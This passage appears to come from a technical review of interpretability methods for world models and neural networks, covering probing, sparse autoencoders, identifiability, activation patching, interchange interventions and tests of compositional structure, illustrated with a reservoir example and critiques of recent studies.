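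| Probed representation | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Untrained model | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| IRIS, linear probe | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, MLP probe | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, MLP probe | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

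The nearly perfect scores for the paddle and the score counter are the least informative, because a probe on raw pixels does just as well. The ball is better evidence, because probes can recover its position from both models' internal states but not from raw pixels, where the R² is negative and the probe did worse on new frames than guessing the average position. But an R² of 0.58 still means a typical error of about 65% of the standard deviation of the ball's vertical position, which is too much for planning a shot. In Pong, which has a simpler screen, linear probes reached an R² of about 0.97 for the ball.

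In IRIS, most of the position information is already present before the transformer processes the tokens. A probe on the tokenizer, which turns frames into tokens, scores 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and a probe on the transformer scores only 0.02 higher. The ball's velocity would be a more interesting variable to probe, because the model has to compute it from more than one frame. Zhang probed single frames for positions and acknowledges that this could miss what the transformer adds.

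The choice of layer also matters. DIAMOND narrows to a bottleneck in the middle and widens again. At the bottleneck, a linear probe for the ball's horizontal position scored 0.81. At a later stage the linear probe fell to −0.27 while an MLP reached 0.91. Someone who tried only linear probes at that stage would have wrongly concluded that the model had lost the ball. (Zhang calls the difference between MLP and linear scores a selectivity gap, which is not the selectivity of Hewitt and Liang.)

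### Testing whether the network uses what a probe reads

Zhang tested whether IRIS uses these representations by shifting the states in its fifth layer along each probe's direction and measuring how much the predicted next tokens changed. Bigger shifts produced bigger changes, with a correlation of at least 0.96, and Zhang concludes that the network does use them. But the experiment had no control with shifts in random directions, and pushing a network's state further from normal will usually change its output more, whatever the direction. The measure also counts any change in the prediction, whether or not the ball moved. Because IRIS has a decoder, a better test would be to shift the state in the direction that supposedly moves the ball left, decode the predicted frame and check whether the ball appears further left. Random shifts of the same length should not move the ball left in this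 way.

*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) trained a linear probe on VideoMAE, a network that learned by filling in hidden parts of videos. The probe had to distinguish physically possible scenes from impossible ones, in which objects vanish, teleport or pass through each other. Its best accuracy was 70.1%, at layer 5, against 50% by chance. Adding five times the probe's unit direction to the layer's states raised the judged probability of "impossible" to 1, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.

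The judge in this experiment was the same probe that had supplied the direction. Before the edit its raw score is w·h + b. After a shift of α along the unit vector w/‖w‖, the score is

w·(h + αw/‖w‖) + b = (w·h + b) + α‖w‖

So the score has to rise by α‖w‖, even if the change has no effect on the rest of the network. Alam also found that edits at layers 6 to 11 had no effect, and interprets this as evidence that the physics representation is at or before layer 5. But edits at these layers could not have changed the output of a probe at layer 5.

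The edits at layers 0 to 4 are somewhat better evidence because the network had to carry those changes forward. The resulting shift at layer 5 still pointed partly in the probe's direction, with a cosine between 0.38 and 0.72 (1 would be exact agreement). Some of this agreement is expected, since each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total and an added vector tends to persist. These results don't show whether the edits would change how VideoMAE fills in a scene.

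### Motion spread over many directions

A probe with a single direction can also miss most of a variable. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) studied V-JEPA 2 and a later version of VideoMAE, partly with simulated videos of a ball rolling in one of eight directions at one of seven speeds. Speed was readable from the earliest layers, but the direction of motion became reliably readable only about a third of the way through the network. At the same depth in V-JEPA 2, the accuracy of probes that distinguish possible from impossible scenes rose from near chance to 85–95%.

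To estimate how many dimensions a variable occupies, they repeated these steps:

1. Train a linear probe for the variable. For the direction of motion θ, the probe outputs sin θ and cos θ, so that 359° and 1° count as neighbours.
2. Remove from every state the part that lies along the probe's weights.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and stop when it does little better than chance.

In V-JEPA 2, probes kept finding direction even after the signal found by earlier probes was removed. If the network kept direction in one two-dimensional plane, the second probe should find almost nothing. Estimates of how many dimensions carry direction in the layers around the transition range from about 40 to 136, depending partly on the threshold for stopping. These estimates may be too high because, with fewer than 400 videos and 1,024 dimensions, each probe locates the signal imprecisely, so removing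 what it finds leaves some of the signal for the next one.

The editing experiment supports the main conclusion without relying on the count. Joseph and colleagues trained a sequence of probes on 240 videos and used them to change the represented direction in 103 others to 90°. They then read the result with a separate probe trained only on those 103 videos. Without edits, the reading was 82.9° from the target on average. Edits along one to five probes left an error above 50°, and edits along twenty reduced it to 11.9°.

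This is a much better design than measuring the effect with the same probe that defined the edit, but the final measurement still relies on a probe. Running V-JEPA 2's predictor on the edited states would show whether the ball's predicted path also turned.

If a network represents a variable in a distributed code, overwriting one direction may leave most copies of the variable unchanged. The failed edit would then look like evidence that the network doesn't use the variable. One response is distributed alignment search, which uses the effects of edits to learn which subspace to edit. It belongs with the tests of causal relations.

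Joseph and colleagues go further and argue that the network has no shared, reusable variable for direction. The dimensions that carry direction overlap with those for physical plausibility by only 7–13%, about as much as random subspaces of that size would. They take this to rule out reuse, but the evidence seems weaker than that, because a scene's plausibility doesn't depend on which way the ball is rolling. A network could compute plausibility from the direction at successive moments and store the result in completely different dimensions. When they blocked attention between nearby patches and moments in the layers around the transition, the R² for direction fell from 0.97 to 0.14 and accuracy on plausibility fell from 78.3% to 61.7%, while image classification barely changed. So direction and plausibility depend on some of the same computation, even though their dimensions overlap little.

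### Sparse autoencoders for variables that nobody has named

Probes find only what someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It rewrites each latent state h as a combination of many features, few of them active at once. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the standard objective as the average over recorded states of

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where z = E(h)

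The encoder E produces the feature activations z, and the decoder D rebuilds the state from them, using one direction per feature. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt state. The second adds up the sizes of the activations, and λ sets how strongly training discourages the use of features. Designers usually fix the length of each decoder direction at 1. Otherwise, training could shrink every activation and lengthen the directions to compensate, which would lower the penalty without making the activations sparser.

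The dictionary usually has several times as many features as the state has dimensions. Training it requires a large, varied collection of states. A researcher then looks at when each feature is most active and proposes what it stands for. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), a study of robot-control models, records the episode and time step of every state so researchers can follow a feature through a run. As with probes, a plausible name doesn't show that the model uses the feature. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) tests this by fixing a feature at a large value while the robot's network runs.

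The penalty shrinks the readings. If a feature's true strength is x, the autoencoder chooses the reading z that minimises (x − z)² + λz, which is z = x − λ/2. With λ = 1, an inflow of 4 reads as 3.5. Top-k autoencoders avoid this shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest activations. Reported values of k are mostly between 32 and 150.

More seriously, sparsity can merge variables that people need to keep apart. In the reservoir records, the gate opens to 3 on exactly the days when the inflow is 4. Suppose the network represents "gate open" and "inflow at its maximum" along two perpendicular directions, each with strength 1. Describing such a day with two features incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing halfway between the two directions is equally accurate with an activation of √2, so its penalty is about 1.41λ. The autoencoder will therefore tend to learn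 one feature, "open gate on a wet day", even though the network represents the two quantities separately.

The autoencoder can also split one variable into many features. If the variable is a direction of motion, represented as a circle, four features (right, left, up and down) are enough to reconstruct every state. But motion at 45° then incurs a sparsity penalty of about 1.41λ, compared with λ for a feature dedicated to 45°. With a large enough dictionary, the autoencoder may therefore divide the circle into narrow sectors, and someone has to notice that dozens of features belong to one variable.

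A related problem is absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for words starting with S that does not activate on "short" because a feature for that word activates instead. A feature for high water that failed to activate in one kind of flood would be a bad basis for a safety check.

In poorly tuned autoencoders, 10–50% of features are dead, meaning they almost never activate. One common rule counts a feature as dead if it activates on less than 0.01% of inputs. With daily data, that would include a feature that responds only to a flood that comes once in thirty years, so it's worth checking what the rarest features respond to before discarding them.

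Barez and colleagues also report that two autoencoders trained on the same data with different random seeds can find substantially different features. A researcher can train several and keep the features that recur, which removes some accidents of training. This does not remove merged features, such as the one for an open gate on a wet day, because the same penalty would produce them every time.

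Barez and colleagues consider probes and other supervised methods more direct for variables that people can already name. It therefore makes sense to start with probes for the variables a plan would mention, then train an autoencoder on what those probes leave unexplained.

### Why observation alone does not fix the variables

Better algorithms cannot remove all of this ambiguity. Suppose two tributaries feed the reservoir. Let u and v be the amounts by which their flows differ from average, and suppose that u and v are independent and follow the same bell curve, with variance 1. Now define

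a = (u + v)/√2 and b = (u − v)/√2

The new pair is also independent, follows the same bell curve and contains the same information. A network that stores a and b can make the same forecasts as one that stores u and v, and no amount of unlabelled river data favours either description. The difference matters once engineers divert the first tributary, because this changes one variable in one description and both variables in the other.

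Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2019, in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Two or more independent latent variables can all be mixed together in infinitely many ways without changing the distribution of the observations, so recovering the original variables requires assumptions or extra information. They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets and found that the random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method.

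A probe avoids the identifiability problem because whoever supplies the labels has already chosen the variable. A sparse autoencoder relies on the assumption that few features are active at once, which fails when variables always occur together. Causal representation learning, which tries to recover causal variables from raw data, uses other kinds of information.

**Several environments.** Suppose that in a second valley the variance of v is 4 while that of u is still 1. The flows u and v remain independent, but a and b now have a covariance of (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5. Requiring the right variables to be independent in both valleys therefore rules out a and b. This test works only if the environments change the variances of u and v by different amounts. If both variances had risen to 4, a and b would have remained independent.

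**Time.** Suppose the first tributary changes slowly, with a correlation of 0.9 between one day's flow and the next, while the second has a correlation of only 0.2. Each of u and v depends only on its own past, but today's a has a covariance of (0.9 − 0.2)/2 = 0.35 with tomorrow's b, so the mixed variables appear to influence each other. If both tributaries changed at the same rate, this covariance would be zero, and time would not help distinguish u and v from a and b.

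**Interventions.** The variables in a causal model are usually not independent (inflow affects the gate, for example), so a search for independent quantities can mislead. *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Chandler Squires and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem for linear causal models in which a researcher observes only linear mixtures of the variables. The paper proves that one intervention on each latent variable is enough to identify all of them. If even one variable lacks an intervention, different models fit the data equally well. The order and units of the variables remain undetermined, but this does no harm.

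People who study a world model can often create this extra information. With a simulator, they can render two scenes that differ only in the position of one ball and subtract the resulting latent states. If the model has an explicit transition function, they can apply two different actions to the same state and see which parts of the next state differ. Repeating this from many states separates what the action reliably affects from what happened to change alongside it.

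The variables can be separated only if training favored keeping them apart. If the gate stands at 3 only when the inflow is 4, a network trained on those records can use one number for both without losing accuracy. If it does, no probe or autoencoder can separate them. The engineers would have to retrain the network with records that include days when the gate opened at a lower inflow.

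## Establishing which variables act on which

Suppose probes have found directions in a latent state for the inflow, the gate and the level. An arrow from the gate to the level means that changing the gate variable while holding the others fixed will change the level that the network computes. Two variables can rise and fall together in every recording with no arrow between them, so the researcher has to edit the variables to find out whether there is one.

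### Activation patching

Patching needs two runs that differ in the variable of interest and, as far as possible, in nothing else. Take a network that forecasts the level from the inflow and the gate. In the clean run the inflow is 3 and the gate is at 1, and the forecast is 8. In the corrupted run the inflow is again 3 but the gate is at 3, and the forecast is 6. The researcher reruns the corrupted input, overwrites one component with its value from the clean run, and measures how much of the clean forecast comes back. Challagundla and colleagues report this as a recovery rate:

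recovery = (m_patched − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted)

Here m is any single number measured on the output, such as the forecast level. If the patch moves the forecast from 6 to 7.5, the recovery is 1.5/2 = 0.75. Their tool limits the recovery to between 0 and 1, but the raw value is worth keeping. A patched forecast of 5 gives −0.5, which means the component pushes the forecast the other way, and a forecast of 9 gives 1.5, an overshoot. With the limits applied, these would appear as "no effect" and "full recovery".

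A high recovery rate shows that a component matters, but its effect may pass through other variables. Suppose the network has also learned the operators' rule and sets its own gate variable from the inflow. Raising the inflow from 3 to 4 then moves the gate variable from 1 to 3, and the forecast falls from 8 to 7. If the researcher makes the same edit while holding the gate variable at 1, the forecast rises to 9. So the total effect of the inflow is −1 and the direct effect is +1. A graph for planning needs the direct effects, because a planner may replace the operators' rule.

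In a recurrent world model, variables can also affect one another across time steps. To test for these effects, the researcher edits a variable at one step and reads the others at later steps. This works best in an imagined rollout, because if the model still receives camera frames, the encoder may correct the edited state at the next frame, and a real causal effect will look like a brief disturbance.

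Exact patching takes a separate run for every connection. With 100,000 connections and 1,000 pairs of inputs, that is a hundred million runs. Attribution patching replaces them with an estimate from the gradient:

estimated effect = (h′ − h) × dm/dh

where h is the component's present value and h′ the value to be patched in. One pass forward and one backward give the estimate for every component at once. It fails where the response is not a straight line. Suppose the output is max(0, h − 2), so that nothing happens until h exceeds 2. Patching h from 1 to 5 raises the output by 3, but the gradient at h = 1 is zero and so is the estimate. Averaging the gradient over five evenly spaced points between 1 and 5 gives 0.8, and an estimate of 3.2. This version is called attribution patching with integrated gradients, and it costs a few times as much.

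Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, compared these options on language models. One task was to finish sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name. Each method had to find a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that does the task. The benchmark patches everything outside the circuit C and computes

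f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where N is the whole network and ∅ is the network with every component patched. This is the recovery rate again, for many components together. The score is the average distance between f and 1 over circuits of different sizes, so 0 is best.

For GPT-2 on the names task, random circuits scored 0.75, exact patching 0.02 and the integrated-gradients approximation 0.03. For Qwen-2.5, a somewhat larger model, exact patching did much worse than the approximation, scoring 0.49 against 0.02. This is surprising because the approximation estimates the exact effect. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this is partly because exact patching took so long to run that they had to use fewer examples. They also note that scoring each connection separately may not predict the effect of cutting many together, a problem that the approximation shares.

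They also tested the methods on a network trained to contain a known circuit, so the rankings could be checked directly. Each score is the probability that a method ranks a connection in the circuit above one outside it. The best method scored 0.81, random ranking 0.44, and exact patching 0.28. Even on this small problem, the best method ranked about a fifth of these pairs in the wrong order.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports further gains from a later shared task, several from averaging methods and others from dropping connections whose effect changed sign between samples of the data. In a world model, dropping such connections can discard real causes. In the reservoir network, for example, raising the inflow from 0 to 1 raises the forecast, while raising it from 3 to 4 lowers the forecast through the gate. The effect changes sign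 because the operators' rule has a threshold.

### Interchange interventions

Patching components one by one builds a graph from the bottom up. Another method is to write a complete causal model by hand and test whether the network follows it.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a + b + c, and someone thinks that it first stores S = a + b at some place in its activations and then adds c. The test is called an interchange intervention:

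1. Run the network on the base input (1, 2, 3). The output is 6.
2. Run it on the source input (4, 5, 6) and record the activations at the place where S should be. In the causal model, S is now 9.
3. Run the base input again, with those activations copied in.
4. Compare the output with the causal model's answer under the same edit, which is 9 + 3 = 12.

An output of 6 would mean that the place had no effect on the sum, and 15 would mean that it carried the whole source input. An output of 12 is consistent with S but doesn't prove it, because the edited sum would also be 12 if the place stored b + c (1 + 11) or a + c (2 + 10). A source input of (4, 7, 20) would distinguish the three possibilities, since the edited sum would be 14 for a + b, 28 for b + c and 26 for a + c.

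Missing arrows need their own tests. The claimed model has no arrow from c to S, so copying in the activations from a run on (1, 2, 9) should leave the output at 6. If the output becomes 12, the copied activations also carry c.

The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which the network and the causal model agree:

accuracy = (number of pairs with the same output after the edit) / (number of pairs)

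For a forecast in metres, one would count outputs within a set tolerance, or report the average error. The choice of pairs strongly affects the score. Mueller and colleagues test whether a language model adds two-digit numbers by carrying a one. With 17 + 25 as the base and 30 + 47 as the source, the edit should remove the carry and turn 42 into 32. But if pairs were picked at random, about half would have the same carry in both sums, and a patch that did nothing would score about 50%. The test therefore needs mostly pairs where the edit should change the answer, with a smaller set where it shouldn't.

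Researchers test for causal abstraction, which Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern defined in 2019. It requires a map from the network's states to the values of the causal model's variables, such that intervening on the network and then applying the map gives the same result as applying the map first and then intervening on the causal model. In the strictest version, each variable has its own set of neurons and no two sets overlap. The definition covers every possible intervention, but in practice researchers use only values that some input would produce, and they compare outputs, so high accuracy provides only part of the evidence that the definition requires.

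### Learning where a variable is

Networks often spread a variable over many neurons. Suppose a layer of the adding network has two numbers,

h₁ = 0.6S − 0.8c and h₂ = 0.8S + 0.6c

and the output is −0.2h₁ + 1.4h₂, which equals S + c. The base input (1, 2, 3) gives the state (−0.6, 4.2) and the source (4, 5, 6) gives (0.6, 10.8). Copying only the first number changes the output to 5.76, and copying only the second changes it to 15.24. But S is present, along the direction (0.6, 0.8). It rises by 6 between the two runs, so the right edit adds 6 × (0.6, 0.8) to the base state. The result is (3, 9), and the output is 12.

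Distributed alignment search, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced, finds such directions by training:

1. Choose a layer, a position and the number k of dimensions that the variable may occupy.
2. Start with a random orthogonal matrix W, which rotates the state into new coordinates Wh.
3. For each pair, replace the first k rotated coordinates of the base with those of the source, rotate back and let the network finish.
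4. Adjust W by gradient descent so that the output matches the causal model's answer. The network's own weights stay fixed.
5. Measure the accuracy on pairs that played no part in the training.

This has to be repeated for every variable, layer and position. It also requires someone to write a causal model first.

*MIB* compared this search with several ways of choosing features that other methods had already produced. In the shared task a single team entered two extensions, which add a bend (a tanh function) to the map. The larger one also used a small neural network during training. These are percentages for Llama-3.1 8B as Arad and colleagues give them, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

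| Method | City's continent | City's country | Position of the right answer | Carried one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole state | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 46 (68) | 35 (45) |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 58 (65) | 38 (55) |
| Selected neurons | 68 (80) | 53 (59) | 66 (73) | 47 (58) |
| Distributed alignment search | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 77 (91) | 54 (65) |
| With tanh | 84 (89) | 70 (79) | – | 53 (65) |
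| With tanh and a small network | 83 (89) | 70 (78) | 81 (94) | – |

Sparse autoencoder features did no better than selected neurons, which is disappointing given the compute needed to train the autoencoders. The column for the carried one is the most instructive. The model answers about 96% of these additions correctly, yet at the best layer about a third of the edits gave an answer that carrying does not predict. The search may have missed the variable, or the model may add in some other way. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found that language models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics, which would explain the unpredicted answers. A model can get the right answers without following the textbook causal graph, so the edits are a better test of the graph than the number of correct sums.

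A planner should expect lower scores than these, because *MIB* leaves out every example that the model gets wrong. The causal models also have only a few variables each, far fewer than even a small physical scene would need.

### Attribution graphs

When nobody has a causal model to propose, an attribution graph can suggest one. Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They train a relative of the sparse autoencoder that reads the state entering a layer and predicts what that layer and later ones will add to it, again through a few active features. These features then stand in for the original layers. For one particular input, the researchers also freeze the attention patterns, which determine the positions a model copies information from. With those fixed, each feature's input is a plain sum:

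input to feature j = Σ (activation of feature i × weight from i to j) + error

Each term of the sum is an arrow in the graph. If "gate open" has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.8 into "level falling", it contributes 1.6 to the sum. "Heavy rain" might contribute −0.4 and the error term 0.3, for a total of 1.5. The error term is whatever the features do not capture. Researchers then remove weak arrows, group related features, and test the remaining graph by editing features in the original network.

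One forward pass yields a whole graph, whereas patching needs a run for every arrow. But the graph describes only a single input. Finding a general rule requires comparing graphs from many inputs, and features that were inactive on all of them will still be missing. Because the attention is frozen, the graph also doesn't show why attention moved information from one position and not another.

When the substitute features replaced the original layers, the model gave the same output in about half of cases. The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, reports satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts tried. Anthropic also reported that a person needed several hours to read the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words. Graphs for a world model's rollout would probably be larger, because they would also include connections between time steps.

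### A circuit for memory in DreamerV3

Most of this evidence comes from language models, but *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* (Sobotka, 2025) examines a recurrent world model. Sobotka searches for the part of DreamerV3 that stores and uses memory. The search is differentiable, so gradient descent can select what to keep. It found circuits that still performed the task fully with as little as 0.16% of the original parameters. Sobotka also used the circuits to decide where to edit the network to change the agent's behaviour, and the edits succeeded 90% of the time on average.

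The editing result is good evidence that these parameters affect what the agent does. It doesn't identify the causal links between variables that a planner needs, such as "having seen the key affects which door the agent expects to open". A circuit of parameters has no named variables, and this one still contains 16,000 parameters (0.16% of ten million).

Sobotka also found that the circuits appear early in training, and that keeping only their parameters can improve a network that has not finished training. So choosing which parameters to keep can add skill as well as reveal what the network has already learned. Other researchers have found parts of untrained image classifiers that perform well without any change to their weights. Running the same search on an untrained copy of DreamerV3 would show how much of the performance comes from the search.

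### When a perfect score means little

The adding network shows how an interchange test can succeed for the wrong model, even with only a linear map. Suppose a layer holds a, b and c as three separate numbers and the next layer adds them all at once, so the network never computes a + b separately. Swapping along the direction (1, 1, 0) still gives the answer of the causal model that adds a + b first, for every pair of inputs. For example, swapping from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 2, 3) gives (4, 5, 3), which adds up to 12. Swapping along (0, 1, 1) gives a perfect score for the rival model that adds b + c first.

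One response is to look for a later layer that still carries a + b but no longer has enough information to recover a and b separately. If such a layer exists, the network has really combined them.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove something much more general. If the map between the network and the causal model can be any invertible function, then any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that performs the task. The proof assumes the following:

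- The possible inputs can be listed, as sentences and digital images can.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- In every layer, some state exists that would produce any desired output.
- The network has enough room to arrange the algorithm's variables in the right order.

Roughly, the map can identify the inputs involved in the swap from the activations, look up the answer that the algorithm requires, and put the layer into a state that produces it. The map then performs the computation that anyone relying on the test would attribute to the network.

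Experiments showed that such maps can be learned. On the names task, Sutter and colleagues matched an algorithm almost perfectly to language models with random weights, and to small trained models that cannot do the task. In their 410-million-parameter model, a flexible map scored nearly 100% at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task at about step 3,000. A linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's ability.

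The theorem guarantees that a matching map exists, but not that it works on new data. The flexible maps generalised to new sentences with familiar names but failed when the names hadn't appeared in training, so holding out random examples is too weak a check. For the reservoir, the researcher would train the map on some inflows and test it on others. The researcher should also run the same search on an untrained copy of the network, and should start with the simplest map, adding flexibility only if there is independent reason to think the variable is stored in a curved way.

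This matters for the better scores in the last two rows of the table. Arad and colleagues cite the theorem and ask for more controls before anyone treats those gains as evidence of variables in the model. The version with only a tanh did about as well as the more flexible one, which is somewhat reassuring.

### Patches that create an effect

In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described how a patch can change the output through a path that the network doesn't normally use. Suppose a state has two numbers, x and y. The inflow determines x, which no later computation uses, and the output depends on y, which is 0 on every ordinary input. If x is 0 in the base run and 4 in the source run, the states differ by (4, 0), and the part of that difference along the direction halfway between the two axes is (2, 2). Patching the base run along that direction therefore sets y to 2, and the output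 changes as the inflow should change it. The direction passes the test for carrying the inflow, although the network never uses x.

Swapping x alone or y alone has no effect here, so one check is to split the direction into the part that later layers respond to and the part they ignore. In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues (including Geiger, an author of both papers) argued that sound explanations can also fail this kind of check, and attributed the illusions found in practice to how the directions had been trained and tested. The earlier example with two numbers supports the first point. Half of the squared length of (0.6, 0.8) lies along a direction that the output ignores, but keeping only the other half changes the answer from 12 to 15, even though S is there. It seems best to treat a failed split as a reason to look at the edited state. If the edit sets y to 2 and no real input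 ever does so, the result is weak evidence about how the network normally works.

Edits can produce impossible states even without a dormant path. Mueller and colleagues prefer values from real inputs to noise or zeros, because each component then takes a value that it would actually have. The combination can still be new. Copying "gate at 3" into a day with no inflow, for example, creates a state that never occurs in the reservoir records. The Mahalanobis distance, one of the scores in Challagundla and colleagues' tool, measures this:

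d = √( (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) )

where μ is the mean of the recorded states and Σ their covariance. Applied to the inflow and the gate alone, it is at most 2 for the recorded days, and about 4.5 for a gate at 3 with no inflow, though each value is ordinary by itself. An arrow that appears only in edits far outside the recorded range should be marked as extrapolation.

### Backups

A patch can also miss a real arrow. When Kevin Wang and colleagues disabled the parts of GPT-2 that supply the right name in the names task, other parts took over and the model still did well. Suppose a flood warning switches on if either of two internal signals is on, and both are on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run. Turning one signal off in the clean run changes nothing, so the researcher might delete its arrow, but turning the same signal on in the corrupted run switches the warning on. If the warning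 needed both signals, only the change to the clean run would affect it.

Patching in both directions catches the simple cases. Detecting larger backups requires editing several variables together. Since 200 variables have 19,900 pairs and over 1.3 million triples, researchers usually test groups they have some reason to suspect, such as variables with nearly identical readings.

### From arrows in the network to causes in the world

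An arrow that passes these tests accurately describes the network but, as with the logbook, may be wrong about the reservoir. Checking whether it is right about the reservoir requires trials in the environment.

Sorting the arrows by where they occur is a useful first step. Inside an encoder, arrows run from evidence to conclusions, as in the network that estimates inflow from the level and the gate. If someone pumps a metre of water into the reservoir, the network's inflow estimate will rise even though no more rain has fallen. Arrows in the transition, from one state and action to the next state, are more likely to represent causes in the world.

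For each candidate arrow, the researcher should write down the predicted direction, size and delay of the effect before running any trials. The trials should include settings that were used in neither the network's training data nor the extraction work. The researcher can then compare the effect predicted by the extracted graph with the effects measured in the network and in the environment. If the graph doesn't match the network, the extraction is wrong. If the graph and the network match each other but not the environment, the network has learned something false.

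For the logbook, the graph and the network both give +0.5 metres for opening the gate from 1 to 3, but the true effect is −2 metres. In a trial with random gate settings, each day's level also varies with the rain, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 metres. With n days at each setting, the standard error of the difference is 2/√n metres. With sixteen days at each setting, it is 0.5 metres, so the two answers are five standard errors apart and the trial will almost certainly show which is right. Showing that an arrow is absent takes longer, because the trial can only limit how large the effect might be.

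A simulator makes this much easier. The researcher saves a state, runs it twice with the same random noise and changes only the gate. The rain is identical in the two runs, so a single pair shows the full difference of −2. Many pairs from different starting states show where the effect depends on other variables. But a simulator contains its designers' assumptions about the world. If they left out seepage through the dam, a network trained on its output will leave it out too, and comparing the two won't reveal the omission. At least a few of the arrows that a plan depends on should be tested on the real system.

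When a trial contradicts an arrow, the engineers can retrain the network on data that includes the trial, or correct the arrow in the extracted graph by hand. Correcting the graph is quicker and may be good enough for planning. But the corrected graph no longer describes the network faithfully, so the engineers should record which arrows came from the network and which from measurement.

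## Finding how the parts combine

Suppose ten reservoirs lie along one river, and each has a gate with three settings. There are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways to set the gates, and a century of daily records would cover fewer than 37,000 of them. Someone planning how to lower the water at a town by Friday will often need predictions for combinations that have never occurred. A network can reliably make these predictions only if it has learned something like one rule for how a gate changes the water behind it and another for how released water reaches the next reservoir, and applies both along the whole river.

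A model with this compositional structure is also much easier to check, because people can study one gate rule and ten sets of measurements instead of tens of thousands of cases. A causal graph doesn't show whether a network has such structure, because every arrow can be right even if the network has learned a separate function for each gate.

### Three tests

Each part should have its own subspace of the latent state. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, look for these subspaces by varying one part at a time:

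1. Hold every part but one fixed, and run the network on many histories of the remaining part.
2. Subtract the average state, so that only the effect of that part is left.
3. Repeat with the other parts fixed at different values, pool the results, and find the few directions that account for most of the variation.
4. Do the same for every part, and compare the number of directions the parts need separately with the number they need together.

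If five parts need two directions each and ten together, they share none. If they need only six together, some of the subspaces overlap.

Some overlap is acceptable, because the shared directions may hold only a spare copy of the information. A further check is to delete one part's directions from every state and train new probes on what remains. Probes for that part should now fail, and probes for the other parts should do as well as before.

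The parts should also behave the same way in new combinations. Engineers can test this by keeping some combinations out of the training data. For example, they can drop every day when gates 2 and 5 were both open but keep the days when only one was. The network's error on the dropped days should then be close to its error on days with familiar combinations. If somebody else trained the network, engineers can use a simulator to generate combinations that the training data lacked.

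This test requires knowing the right way to combine the parts. If opening gate 2 alone raises the water at the town by 0.5 metres and opening gate 5 alone raises it by 0.3, opening both may not raise it by 0.8, because water released at gate 2 has to pass gate 5. The correct rise comes from a water balance. A network that added the two effects would be modular but could still predict the wrong water level.

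Finally, an edit to one part should change everything that depends on it and nothing else. Copying in the state for "gate 3 open" should lower reservoir 3, raise reservoir 4 soon after and leave reservoir 2 unchanged. Before making the edit, the researcher should write down what should and should not change. If reservoir 4 doesn't rise, the network may hold another copy of the gate's state that the edit missed.

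### Belief states

The clearest evidence comes from artificial data, because the researchers know what the parts are. They usually use hidden Markov models, which are processes that move at random between hidden states and emit a symbol at each step. An observer who sees only the symbols can do no better than keep a probability for each hidden state and update it after every symbol x:

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1)

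Here η is the list of current probabilities, called the belief state. Entry (i, j) of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the chance that a process in state i emits x and moves to state j. The denominator is the sum of the entries in the numerator, so the new probabilities add up to 1.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the symbols of a process with three hidden states. A belief state assigns a probability to each hidden state. Because the three probabilities sum to 1, each belief state can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and for this process the possible points form a fractal. A linear map from the network's 64 activations reproduced the fractal. When the researchers refitted the map with the belief states shuffled among the inputs, it sent every point to the centre of the triangle, so the pattern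 was not an artefact of the fitting.

In a second process, many belief states gave the same forecast for the next symbol and differed only in their forecasts for later symbols. All the layers together represented these states accurately, but the last layer alone did not. Because a plan depends on more than the next step, anyone extracting a model for planning should search every layer.

Language models also represent belief states for processes that appear only in a prompt. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models sequences of 20,000 symbols from 40 processes. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99. Editing the belief-state subspace towards the correct belief state left the predictions about as good as before, while editing it towards unrelated belief states made them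 much worse.

### Storing two processes separately

None of these experiments shows whether a network represents two processes separately. Suppose a station has two pumps, each either working or broken. Describing an observer's beliefs fully takes three numbers, because there are four joint states and their probabilities sum to 1. If the pumps fail independently, two numbers are enough. If the first pump works with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.6, the probability that both work is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and the other three probabilities can be calculated in the same way.

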